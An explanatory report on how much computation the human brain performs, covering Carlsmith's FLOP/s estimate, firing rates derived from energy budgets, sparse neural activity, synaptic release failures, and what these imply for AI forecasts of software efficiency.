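# Noise, redundancy and overhead in neural computation

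## What is being counted when people estimate the brain's computation?

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. Since at least the 1950s, scientists have tried to express what these cells do in the units of computer engineering, usually operations per second. The brain learns to speak, reason and plan, so the amount of computation it does is evidence about how much those abilities require.

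Published estimates of the brain's computation range from about 10¹² operations per second (a one followed by twelve zeros) to 10⁴³. Much of that spread comes from differences in what is counted. The usual method counts the signals that pass between neurons and assigns each a number of arithmetic operations. This count may be too high if some signals are unreliable, duplicated, or devoted to running the body, and too low if neurons also do work that these signals don't capture.

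### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron has a cell body, branches that receive most of its input (the dendrites), and a long fibre that carries its output (the axon). Input from other neurons raises or lowers the voltage across its outer membrane. If the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief all-or-nothing electrical pulse that travels down the axon. A neuron's firing rate is the average number of spikes it fires per second, measured in hertz (Hz).

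The axon ends at synapses, which are junctions with other cells. A spike that reaches a synapse can make it release small packets of a chemical transmitter, which crosses a narrow gap and shifts the voltage of the receiving neuron. The size of that shift is the synaptic strength, the counterpart of a weight in an artificial neural network. Synaptic strengths change with experience, and neuroscientists attribute much of learning to these changes.

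Brains also signal through neuromodulators such as dopamine, which spread among groups of neurons and change how they respond or learn. Glia, the non-neuronal cells that surround neurons and are about as numerous, take part in some signalling too.

Computer processing is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as an addition or multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out that neurons do not perform arithmetic on stored numbers, so any FLOP/s figure for a brain converts neural activity into arithmetic operations. The unit also leaves out memory and data movement, which are now the main hardware bottlenecks in simulating mammalian brains, ahead of processing power, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

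### Carlsmith's calculation

The estimate that much recent work borrows comes from Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) after consulting more than 30 experts. He wanted to know how many FLOP/s would be enough, with the right software, to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can perform. His main approach, the "mechanistic method", adds up the cost of modelling the brain's signalling:

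Total FLOP/s = standard neuron signalling + learning + other signalling

Standard signalling includes the effect of spikes at synapses and each neuron's "decision" to fire. The synaptic part is a product of three numbers:

FLOP/s at synapses = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOPs per spike

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
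| Spikes through synapses per second, whole brain | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ |
| FLOPs per spike through a synapse | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

The first row follows from roughly 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. Carlsmith bases the second mostly on the brain's energy supply, which could not sustain much faster firing.

The low figure of one FLOP per spike assumes a simple synapse, with the receiving neuron in effect keeping a running total of its inputs. A spike either arrives or does not, so a model only has to add the synaptic strength to the total, without multiplying. The high figure includes more detail. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOPs for how each spike's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and Carlsmith goes up to 100 to leave a margin for other complications.

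The low and high totals differ by a factor of 10,000. The synapse count and the firing rate each contribute a factor of ten, and the FLOPs per spike contribute a factor of 100. The midpoints of the ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 3 × 10¹⁴ synapses, 0.3 spikes per second and 10 FLOPs per spike, which multiply to about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

All of this assumes that a silent synapse requires no computation. Some brain simulations update every synapse at every time step, often a millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived. At one FLOP per update, this takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s before adding any biological detail. Carlsmith lists the assumption about silent synapses first among the reasons his range could be too low.

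For firing decisions he allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, depending on how detailed the model neuron is, which again gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s across 10¹¹ neurons. For learning he allows from less than one to 100 FLOPs per spike through a synapse, which also gives an upper end of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He adds nothing for neuromodulators, glia and other mechanisms. He accepts that some of them matter to behaviour, but doubts that they would raise an estimate that already covers spikes and learning, because they are slower than ordinary spikes, less precisely targeted, no more common, or less clearly involved in cognition.

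Carlsmith says he started from one FLOP per spike and then looked at how much an extra factor of 10 to 100 would cover, so the matching ranges should not be read as separate estimates that confirm one another.

He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, and he puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is necessary at under 10%. These are subjective probabilities. He warns that he is not a neuroscientist, that the field has no consensus, and that the experts he spoke to were not a representative sample; he suspects that the way he found them favoured people sympathetic to lower figures. The estimates also don't show how hard it would be to write or train software that uses this much computation well.

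Carlsmith also considers three other methods:

- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already approximate, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales its cost up to the whole brain.
- The limit method starts from the brain's power supply of about 20 watts and the minimum energy that physics demands for erasing a bit of information, which allows at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second.
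- The communication method infers computing capacity from how much information the brain can move around, and he discusses it only briefly.

He gives these methods less weight. The functional method, for example, requires guessing what share of the visual cortex does the same job as an image classifier. Carlsmith (2020) uses guesses he calls "very made-up" in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of the same work, and gets 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s from the visual cortex. He takes that as weak evidence that the mechanistic range is not much too low. The limit method bounds the number of erased bits, and converting that to a bound on FLOP/s requires further assumptions about how the brain computes.

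### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Most recent estimates reuse the same formula or Carlsmith's result from it. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* adopts his 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. *More than MACs* (2025), a paper on brain-inspired hardware, multiplies an average firing rate of 0.7 Hz by the usual 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses to get 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and gives the range in the literature as 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. It attributes the low end to estimates that count only spikes across synapses, and the higher figures to those that add the processing in dendrites and then the slower effects of neuromodulators and glia.

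*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a much higher estimate, about 9 × 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, mainly because it assumes a higher firing rate. It uses the fastest rate that a neuron's recovery time permits, 1,000 to 2,000 Hz, while the other estimates use an average of about 1 Hz or less. The result measures peak capacity. No brain could supply enough energy to run all its neurons at that speed, so the estimate is a poor guide to how much computation a thinking brain does.

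*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, makes a different kind of adjustment. It estimates the computation needed for the hardest tasks by raising Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ by one to two orders of magnitude, on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient. This assumes that a machine will need more operations than a brain for the same work. Anyone who thinks that much of the brain's activity is dispensable would lower the estimate instead.

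None of these papers narrows Carlsmith's range with a new measurement of how much computation a spike represents. Their estimates are close to 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ mostly because they share inputs.

### Three different costs

"The computation the brain does" can mean at least three things, and arguments about the total often slide from one to another.

Simulation cost is the computation needed to reproduce a component's detailed physical behaviour. It has no natural upper limit, because a modeller can always add detail. In their 2008 roadmap for copying brains into computers, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave estimates ranging from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of populations of neurons to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for one that tracks the random behaviour of single molecules.

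Functional cost is the computation needed to do what the component does for the whole system. For example, the simulation cost of a synapse might include the diffusion of transmitter molecules and the opening of each receptor. But if the rest of the brain uses only the resulting small change in a neighbouring neuron's voltage, the synapse's functional cost is one addition.

Another quantity is the least computation with which any method could perform the same cognitive tasks, whether or not the method has parts that correspond to neurons. If a thousand neurons carry the same signal because each alone is unreliable, a functional replacement of every neuron would still compute that signal a thousand times, whereas a different design could compute it once.

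Carlsmith aims at the second of these. He wants a model with only enough detail to preserve performance, and he tests each mechanism by whether it changes the signals a cell sends to other cells. The vocabulary varies between fields, however. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an "emulation" if it reproduces the brain's internal causes at some chosen level of detail, and a "simulation" if it only matches the outputs. Simulation cost therefore measures something close to what they call emulation. They say it is a central and unresolved question which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

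Carlsmith explains the gap between functional cost and the true minimum with an analogy to a bridge. If someone wants to build a brick bridge across a river, and the existing one contains 100,000 bricks, they know that 100,000 are enough. They can't tell from the old bridge whether fewer would do, or how many.

The same logic makes it easier to show that an amount of computation is enough than to show that it is necessary. One working example proves the first, but proving the second requires ruling out every method that uses less, including those nobody has thought of. Evidence from the brain is therefore most useful as an upper bound on the computation needed. Even that bound is provisional, because nobody has run a whole-brain model on 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and observed it thinking. The claim that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough depends on the argument that simple models of synapses and neurons leave out nothing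 important.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on Carlsmith's project, expected that a broad enough range of tasks would include at least some that use most of the brain's resources and that the brain performs nearly as efficiently as possible. He offered this as a reason to expect the ceiling and the minimum to be close together for those tasks, which would make the brain's budget a fair guide to the minimum. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

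### Overhead or hidden work

There are two opposed claims about how to correct the count. The first is that it includes much overhead, meaning activity that a brain needs because of how it is built but that another system could omit and still do the same cognitive tasks. The neuroscientist Markus Meister told Carlsmith that synapses, unlike silicon, are noisy, and that the brain uses huge numbers of neurons to represent a single variable, probably because one neuron cannot do so robustly. The brain also had to fit into a skull, run on little energy, grow from a limited genome and use slow cells, and evolution could not redesign it from scratch. Carlsmith finds these reasons for a lower number more persuasive than the reasons for a higher one, and says that in further work he would first have examined whether whole groups of neurons can be summarised.

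The second claim is that the count misses work hidden inside and between cells. Erik De Schutter, who builds detailed models of neurons, argues that evolution works by adding complexity, and that there are good reasons for what it has added. Eric Jonas told Carlsmith that active processing in dendrites could conceivably raise the compute needed for a neuron by one to five orders of magnitude over simple addition. Stephen Larson, who works on simulating the 302-neuron worm *C. elegans*, recommends using the most conservative compute estimate as the default until someone has shown which simplifications are safe.

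Much of this comes from a disagreement about the burden of proof. Some researchers start with a simple model that has had some success and want evidence before adding detail, while others start with the full biology and want evidence before leaving anything out. An expert's starting point can determine the answer, because current methods can seldom provide either kind of evidence. Nobody can record all of a neuron's inputs in a living animal, and nobody knows what task most circuits perform.

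The two claims can both be true because they concern different factors in the formula. Overhead reduces the number of spikes and synapses that matter, while hidden work increases the computation needed for each one that does. If 99% of spikes were dispensable and each of the rest needed 100 FLOPs instead of one, the total would not change. An argument that dendrites are powerful, or that neurons are redundant, therefore determines only one factor and not the total.

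### What depends on the answer

The size of the correction matters because forecasters use the brain as a benchmark for AI. If a brain learns to do expert work with far less computation than an AI system needs in training, better algorithms could in principle close the gap. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, written at the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use this reasoning to estimate how far AI software could improve once AI can do all the research at an AI company.

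One estimate multiplies Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, to get 10²⁴ FLOP for a human lifetime of learning. It assumes that the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train and, once trained, gets as much done per operation as a human expert. On these assumptions, the AI's training is four orders of magnitude less efficient than a person's. The estimate widens this gap to a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

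That result depends directly on the brain figure. With 10¹³ FLOP/s in place of 10¹⁵, human learning takes 10²² FLOP and the gap grows to six orders of magnitude. With 10¹⁷ it shrinks to two. At 10²¹, the level that Carlsmith thinks unlikely to be necessary, a lifetime of learning would take 10³⁰ FLOP, more than the assumed training run, and the brain would be no evidence of room for improvement.

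Davidson and Houlden then estimate a further gain of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude from human learning to what they call the effective limits of software. They cut the top figure from 14, partly because some of the gains may overlap. Only some of the gains concern the way brains are built. Overcoming the physical constraints on neural tissue, such as slow communication and learning rules that can use only local information, accounts for a factor of 3 to 100, and better learning algorithms for another 3 to 30. Davidson and Houlden present both factors as guesses. If the 10¹⁵ figure has already been lowered to remove overhead, applying the first factor in full would count some of that overhead twice.

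The largest item concerns data. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper implies that language models train most efficiently with about 20 pieces of text per adjustable parameter. Davidson and Houlden treat the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses as parameters and assume it receives one data point per second for 30 years, or about 10⁹ in total. The Chinchilla ratio would require 2 × 10¹⁵. The researcher Tamay Besiroglu calculated that a system trained at the ideal ratio could match the brain with about 4.5 orders of magnitude less training computation.

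This item is shaky, and the authors acknowledge that the brain may follow quite different scaling rules. Overhead also affects it in the opposite direction from the rest of the argument. If many synapses duplicate one another, the brain has fewer independent parameters than synapses, and its shortage of data is less severe. Redundancy would then reduce the computation needed for human learning, which leaves more room for better software, but it would also remove part of the room that the Chinchilla comparison seemed to offer.

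Davidson and Houlden use the second stretch mainly to mean room upwards, or how much more capable a system could become with the same training computation. They think the room downwards, for reaching human-level ability with less and less computation, could be much smaller, because at some point there is too little computation to train such a system. The brain's own computation is the most direct evidence available on the room downwards, and how useful that evidence is depends on how much of the 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is used for thinking and learning.

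## How often do neurons fire, and how much does that change the estimate?

The estimate is proportional to the average firing rate, so a tenfold error in the rate produces a tenfold error in the total. Older estimates often used much higher rates than recent ones. Carlsmith notes that many of them assume about 100 Hz, including Nick Bostrom's from 1998, while the engineer Carver Mead used 10 Hz in 1990. Carlsmith himself uses 0.1 to 1 Hz. With 10¹⁴ synapses and one FLOP per spike, 100 Hz gives 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and 0.1 Hz gives 10¹³.

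Some neurons can fire at 100 Hz or more, at least briefly, but the formula uses the average rate. Most of the experts Carlsmith consulted used averages of 1 to 10 Hz, higher than the range he based mainly on the brain's energy supply.

### The energy argument

A neuron maintains a voltage across its membrane by pumping sodium out and potassium in. A spike lets sodium back in, both along the neuron and at the synapses it activates. The pumps then remove this sodium using ATP, the molecule that supplies energy inside cells. Dividing the available ATP by the amount one spike uses gives the average firing rate that the brain can sustain.

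Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, calculated these costs for rodents from the anatomy of neurons and the flow of ions. They took an average rate of 4 Hz as an input. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, scaled their costs up to human neurons and solved for the rate instead. Human neurons have longer branches and more synapses, so he estimated that each spike costs 3.3 times as much as in a rat. His calculation covers the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain:

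1. A spike travels to about 17,500 synapses, and Lennie assumes that half of them fail to pass it on. The total cost is 2.4 × 10⁹ ATP molecules. The voltage changes in receiving neurons account for 52% of this, and travel along the axon for 33%.
2. Measurements of glucose use imply that the neocortex consumes 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules per minute.
3. About half of that, 1.7 × 10²¹, powers the sodium and potassium pumps.
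4. The pumps need 1.3 × 10²¹ just to maintain the resting potential, the voltage of a cell that is not firing. This leaves 3.9 × 10²⁰ for spikes.
5. Pumping accounts for 2.2 × 10⁹ of the ATP that each spike costs. Dividing the remaining energy by this number, and by 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons, gives about nine spikes per neuron per minute, or 0.16 Hz.

In this budget, resting potentials take 38% of the neocortex's energy (28% in neurons and 10% in glia), and restoring the ions that spikes displace takes 13%. Most of the rest goes to upkeep unrelated to signalling. A neuron that rarely fires therefore still uses a lot of energy.

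The energy for spikes is a small difference between two large numbers, so the estimated firing rate is sensitive to errors in either. If the pumps use 40% of the neocortex's energy instead of 50%, the average rate falls to 0.02 Hz. If they use 60%, it rises to 0.30 Hz. That is a 15-fold range, although Lennie writes that no single uncertainty has a large effect. The highest published figure for glucose use would give 0.51 Hz. Synaptic reliability matters less, with failure rates between 20% and 80% giving 0.12 to 0.24 Hz.

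Lennie also combined several assumptions that each lower the energy needed per spike or raise the energy available, and got 0.94 Hz. People often treat this as a maximum, although he did not set every input to its limit. On his best estimates, an average of 1.8 Hz in the neocortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

Later work has lowered the estimate of how much energy a spike uses. Attwell and Laughlin had used a figure from the squid giant axon, where four times the theoretical minimum of sodium enters during a spike. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, replaced it with a measurement from mammalian cortex, 1.24 times the minimum. This cuts the estimated energy used by spikes by more than two thirds but leaves the larger amount used at synapses unchanged. With the new value, Lennie's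 estimate of the average firing rate rises from 0.16 to only about 0.22 Hz. A review, *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* (2025), adds that the older budgets may have underestimated the energy needed to recycle the packets of transmitter, which would lower the estimated rate again.

In *Evaluating the gray and white matter energy budgets of human brain function* (2018), Yu, Herman and colleagues compared a calculated energy budget with measurements of human metabolism. They estimated a higher firing rate, about 1.2 Hz in awake human cortex, which is a quarter of the rate in rats. They attribute about 70% of the resting cortex's energy to signalling. *The restless brain* (2015) similarly gives 60 to 80% for signalling in the whole brain, but cautions about the basis for this range. Lennie attributes a far smaller share to spiking, and different definitions can explain only part of the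 difference (Howarth and colleagues, for example, count resting potentials as signalling).

The difference between rats and humans is consistent with Herculano-Houzel (2011), *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, which estimated that glucose use per neuron varies by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates. If a human neuron has about the same energy budget as a rat neuron but uses three times as much energy per spike, it has to fire less often. Estimates that apply rodent firing rates to humans are then likely to be too high.

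*Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) disagrees with these low figures. It calculates that the cortex's power supply of 4.4 watts allows an average firing rate of up to 9.6 Hz, and supports this with recordings of 12.87 Hz in the visual cortex of awake monkeys, along with 3.28 Hz in rats and 1.88 Hz in mice. The monkey figure is above the calculated maximum, so those cells were probably more active than the average neuron.

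The table converts each rate into spikes through synapses. At one FLOP per spike, the last column is also FLOP/s.

| Average rate | Basis | With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 Hz | Lennie, best estimate | 1.6 × 10¹³ to 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| 0.94 Hz | Lennie, assumptions that favour a high rate | 9.4 × 10¹³ to 9.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1.2 Hz | Yu and colleagues | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ to 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
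| 9.6 Hz | *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex*, ceiling | 9.6 × 10¹⁴ to 9.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 Hz | Older estimates | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ |

The energy-based figures are all for the cortex, which contains less than a quarter of the brain's neurons. Most of the others are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and some of them fire much faster. Howarth and colleagues use 50 Hz for its output neurons, the Purkinje cells, and an estimated 3 Hz for its very numerous granule cells. A whole-brain estimate that applies 0.16 Hz everywhere may therefore be too low even if Lennie is right about the cortex.

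The average also changes little when a person concentrates, so a forecaster does not need a separate, much higher rate for hard thinking. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) describes a review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar's laboratory, which found that a brain working on a task uses 5% more energy than a brain at rest. Local areas can change more. Lennie cites measurements in which glucose use in the visual cortex rose by about 50% between darkness and rich visual input.

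### Silent neurons and biased recordings

Direct recordings have often given higher average firing rates than the energy argument allows, partly because the most common technique misses neurons that don't fire. It places an electrode next to neurons and detects their spikes. Shoham and colleagues (2006), in *How silent is the brain*, call these missed cells "dark neurons", by analogy with dark matter. Carlsmith cites an estimate from this group that more than 90% of neurons in the cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent. He also cites Barth and Poulet (2012), who concluded from less selective methods that traditional recordings may strongly favour the most active cells.

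Recording only the active neurons can greatly overestimate a population's average firing rate. If an electrode picks up only the active tenth of a population, and those cells fire at 5 Hz, the average over the whole population could be as low as 0.5 Hz.

Firing rates are very uneven, even among neurons that electrodes detect. *Preconfigured, skewed distribution of firing rates in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex* (2013) reports a distribution close to lognormal in two regions important for memory, meaning that the logarithms of the rates form roughly a bell curve. A few cells fire fast and many fire slowly, and the same cells tend to stay fast or slow across brain states and environments. Okun (2022) finds that a slightly different curve, the gamma distribution, fits well, with a few very active neurons and an excess of slow ones. The typical neuron therefore fires below the average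 rate. The estimate uses the average, which depends heavily on how well a recording samples the few fast cells.

Two-photon imaging detects activity through fluorescence and can observe neurons whether or not they fire. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* (2018) used it to record large groups of neurons in the primary visual cortex of awake monkeys viewing natural images. On average, about 0.5% of the neurons responded to a given image at more than half their maximum strength, a smaller share than earlier electrode recordings had implied. This resembles Lennie's calculation that the energy supply allows about 1 in 312 cortical neurons (0.3%) to fire at 50 Hz at once. The match is loose because the two figures define a strong response differently and fluorescence can miss isolated spikes. *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the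 Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* (2008) found that half the cells in the auditory cortex of awake rats did not respond to any sound tested.

*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026) argues that many visual neurons share in representing an image, and that both low and high firing rates carry information. In its account, a neuron can signal one feature by firing more and another by firing less. This conflicts with the idea that only a handful of neurons matter at any moment, but it is compatible with a low average firing rate, since a widely shared code can use few spikes per cell.

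The blogger Neuroskeptic, in *Silent Neurons*, also rejects a stronger claim, by the researcher Saak Ovsepian, that most neurons are permanently silent. A cell that does not respond to any stimulus in an experiment may respond to one the experimenters did not try. *A latent pool of neurons silenced by sensory-evoked inhibition can be recruited to enhance perception* (2024) reports that other neurons can also silence a cell that could otherwise contribute.

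The recordings support a cortical average of around 1 Hz or somewhat less, and rule out an average of 100 Hz. They can't show whether the human average is closer to 0.16 Hz or 1 Hz, because most of them come from rodents, cats and monkeys, and the human figures are estimated from metabolism.

### Charging for spikes or for time steps

The estimate depends more on whether a model updates synapses only when spikes arrive or at every time step than on the remaining uncertainty about the firing rate. Suppose the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses and its neurons fire at 1 Hz. A model that does one operation each time a spike reaches a synapse needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. Updating every synapse every millisecond takes 10¹⁷, or 1,000 times as many. This ratio is the number of time steps per second divided by the firing rate, so at 0.16 Hz it rises to more than 6,000.

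Under the second method, the firing rate does not affect the synaptic estimate, because a silent synapse takes as much computation as an active one. The estimate depends instead on the step length, which the modeller chooses. Steps of a tenth of a millisecond would give an estimate of 10¹⁸.

The argument for counting synaptic operations per spike is that a silent synapse with a fixed strength adds nothing to the receiving neuron's total, and a program can skip adding zero. Carlsmith points to a large 2009 cortical simulation by Ananthanarayanan and colleagues that updated each neuron at every time step but each synapse only when a spike arrived.

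The neurons still need regular updates, since their voltage decays between inputs. A simple model neuron takes about 5 to 13 FLOPs per millisecond, so 10¹¹ of them need roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ to 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That is more than the 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for synapses in this example, but about a hundredth of the compute needed to update every synapse.

A spike's effect can last longer than the millisecond in which it arrives, but this doesn't necessarily change the count much. If the effects of many synapses fade at the same rate and simply add up, the model can keep one fading total for the whole neuron. If they interact within separate dendrites, the model needs a total for each place where they interact.

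The case for time steps is strongest when a synapse changes between spikes. For example, its supply of transmitter recovers after use, and learning can alter its strength. If such a change follows a known curve, a program can often calculate it when the next spike arrives. This is harder if the change depends on the receiving neuron's activity or the surrounding chemistry in the meantime. Updating everything on a fixed schedule is also simpler to program, and Carlsmith found that various experts on brain simulation use it by default.

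Another argument for time steps is that silence carries information. This is true, and information theory shows how much. Divide time into milliseconds and let p be the probability that a neuron fires in any one of them. The average information per millisecond, in bits, is at most

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

For a neuron that fires at 1 Hz, p is 0.001 and H is about 0.011 bits per millisecond, or 11.4 bits per second. The single spike contributes about 10 of these bits, and the 999 silent milliseconds together contribute about 1.4.

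A model can use the information in a synapse's silence without a separate operation for each silent synapse. Silence has its effect when few spikes arrive and the receiving neuron's voltage drifts back towards its resting level. Neuroscience News' *Silence is Golden When it Comes to How Our Brains Work* reports that the neuroscientist Joe Tsien proposes that the brain encodes information in the gaps between spikes. A model doesn't need separate operations for these gaps either, because the times of the spikes already determine their lengths.

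A spike-based model includes quiet neurons, but they take little computation to run because they seldom fire. Their low activity doesn't mean they are unimportant. NYU Langone reports experiments in rodents in which the cells that seemed least active during a task may have mattered most for doing it correctly.

The spike is the better unit for estimating how much computation is needed to reproduce a synapse's function, unless the synapse's state needs continuous tracking. The figure of 10¹⁷ or more mostly reflects the computation required by one way of writing a simulation.

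### What the energy is spent on

Spikes use a lot of energy, so an animal that sends many unnecessary ones needs more food, and evolution has had a reason to remove them. William Levy and Victoria Calvert estimated in 2021 that communication, in which they include transmitting spikes and releasing transmitter, consumes 35 times as much energy as computation in the human cortex. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* (2023) uses their result to argue that the brain should represent a stimulus with a few strongly active neurons, because using many weakly active ones would require more communication.

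The factor of 35 depends on which energy uses count as computation and which as communication. In Howarth and colleagues' budget, currents at receiving synapses use 50% of signalling energy and spikes use 21%. If all of those currents count as computation, then computation uses more energy than communication.

Communication also takes a lot of energy in computer chips. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026) cites figures in which fetching two numbers from memory takes about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. A FLOP count for a chip leaves out this movement of data, and a FLOP count for a brain should leave it out too.

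*Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) describes a 1989 calculation in which Ralph Merkle divided the brain's usable power, 10 watts, by the energy a spike needs to jump from one gap in an axon's insulation to the next. He got 2 × 10¹⁵ "operations" per second, which he took to be roughly the number of synaptic operations. But each jump only moves a signal along the axon, without combining it with any other signal.

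## Why do synapses so often fail to pass on a spike?

Many spikes that reach a synapse have no effect on the receiving neuron because the synapse releases no transmitter. In his energy budget, Lennie assumed that release fails half the time, and at some synapses it fails nine times out of ten. The usual formula for the brain's computation still counts at least one operation for every spike that arrives.

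### From spike to release

The end of an axon stores transmitter in vesicles, tiny packets enclosed in membrane. Yuan, Huo and Fang (2018), in *Effects of Metabolic Energy on Synaptic Transmission and Dendritic Integration*, describe a cycle that runs roughly as follows:

1. About 5 to 10% of the vesicles wait close to the membrane that faces the receiving neuron, ready for release.
2. A spike arrives and calcium flows into the end of the axon.
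3. If the calcium triggers a vesicle's release machinery, the vesicle fuses with the membrane and empties its transmitter into the gap. This begins within 0.2 milliseconds of the spike's arrival.
4. If no vesicle fuses, the transmission fails, and the receiving neuron gets no signal from that spike.
5. Calcium returns to its resting level over about 100 milliseconds. The axon recovers the transmitter and refills its vesicles over several seconds.

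The odds of release rise with roughly the fourth power of the calcium concentration, so doubling the calcium multiplies the odds by about 16.

A single vesicle usually has a low chance of fusing. *Local Design Principles at Hippocampal Synapses Revealed by an Energy-Information Trade-Off* (Mahajan and Nadkarni, 2020) simulates a synapse in the rat hippocampus, a region important for memory. The paper's standard example has eight ready vesicles, each with a 3% chance of fusing when a spike arrives. The chance that at least one fuses is 1 − 0.97⁸, or about 22%.

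This release probability changes with recent activity. Calcium left over from one spike makes release more likely at the next (facilitation), and a shortage of ready vesicles makes it less likely (depression). Unreliable synapses tend to facilitate during a burst of spikes, while reliable ones use up their vesicles and depress.

### Measured release probabilities

A textbook that Carlsmith quotes gives average release probabilities from less than 0.1 to more than 0.9 for different synapses. In the rat hippocampus recordings that Mahajan and Nadkarni used, release probabilities range from about 0.05 to 1. *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains* (2012) estimated 0.45 for the visual cortex in rats and 0.31 in cats, but it inferred these values from a model of energy use instead of counting failures. Yuan and colleagues give a range of 0.25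 to 0.5 for most synapses.

Two connected neurons often share several release sites, which makes it less likely that none of them releases, but such complete failures can still be common. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* (2021) cites data from the hippocampus and neocortex that put their probability at 0.3 to 0.4, even with as many as ten sites. That corresponds to a release probability of about 0.1 at each of ten sites.

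Stronger connections fail less often. According to *Columnar Architecture Improves Noise Robustness in a Model Cortical Network* (2015), medium and large connections between pyramidal cells, the neocortex's main excitatory cells, are very reliable, while the weakest fail up to 100% of the time. A failure rate averaged over all synapses therefore overstates how much of the total signal is lost.

Most of these measurements come from slices of brain kept alive in a dish. Most such experiments bathe the tissue in 2 millimolar calcium, whereas the fluid around the human brain may contain as little as 1.2 (de Kock and Feldmeyer, 2023, *Shared and divergent principles of synaptic transmission between cortical excitatory neurons*). Synapses release transmitter more readily when there is more calcium, so these experiments probably make them look more reliable than they are in a living brain.

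### How failures average out

The standard description of release is the binomial model. It assumes that a connection has n release sites, that each site independently releases with probability p, and that each release changes the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount q. The mean response and its variance are then

μ = npq

σ² = np(1 − p)q²

Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the relative variation:

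σ/μ = √((1 − p)/(np))

For one site with release probability p = 0.2, the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is √(0.8/0.2) = 2. For 100 such inputs arriving together, the ratio is √(0.8/20) = 0.2. On average, 20 of the 100 inputs release transmitter, give or take about four.

| Release sites | Relative variation, p = 0.2 | Chance of no release, p = 0.2 | Relative variation, p = 0.5 | Chance of no release, p = 0.5 |
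|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 80% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.89 | 33% | 0.45 | 3% |
| 19 | 0.46 | 1.4% | 0.23 | under 0.001% |
| 100 | 0.20 | close to zero | 0.10 | close to zero |

A neuron with thousands of synapses can receive a fairly steady total input even when each synapse is very unreliable, as long as enough of them are active at once and they fail independently.

Real synapses differ from the model in that release sites are not all alike, one site can release several vesicles, and the responses do not simply add up (Malkin, O'Donnell and Houghton, 2026, *Energy budgets govern synaptic precision and its regulation during plasticity*). The effect of a successful release also varies. In one simulation, a vesicle that emptied at the centre of the synapse opened about 23 of the 130 receptors on the other side, while one that emptied at the edge opened about 11 (Freche, Pannasch and colleagues,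 2011, *Synapse Geometry and Receptor Dynamics Modulate Synaptic Strength*). The formula includes only the variation due to failures, so the true variation is somewhat larger.

### Are human synapses more reliable?

Species differ most clearly in the number of release sites. Molnár, Rózsa and colleagues (2016), in *Human pyramidal to interneuron synapses are mediated by multi-vesicular release*, recorded from pairs of connected neurons in human and rat cortex. In each pair, a pyramidal cell sent signals to a fast-spiking interneuron, a type of inhibitory cell. In both species, the connections had about three points of contact and a single vesicle had a similar effect. But each contact had 6.2 release sites in humans and 1.6 in rats, or about 19 and 5 per connection.

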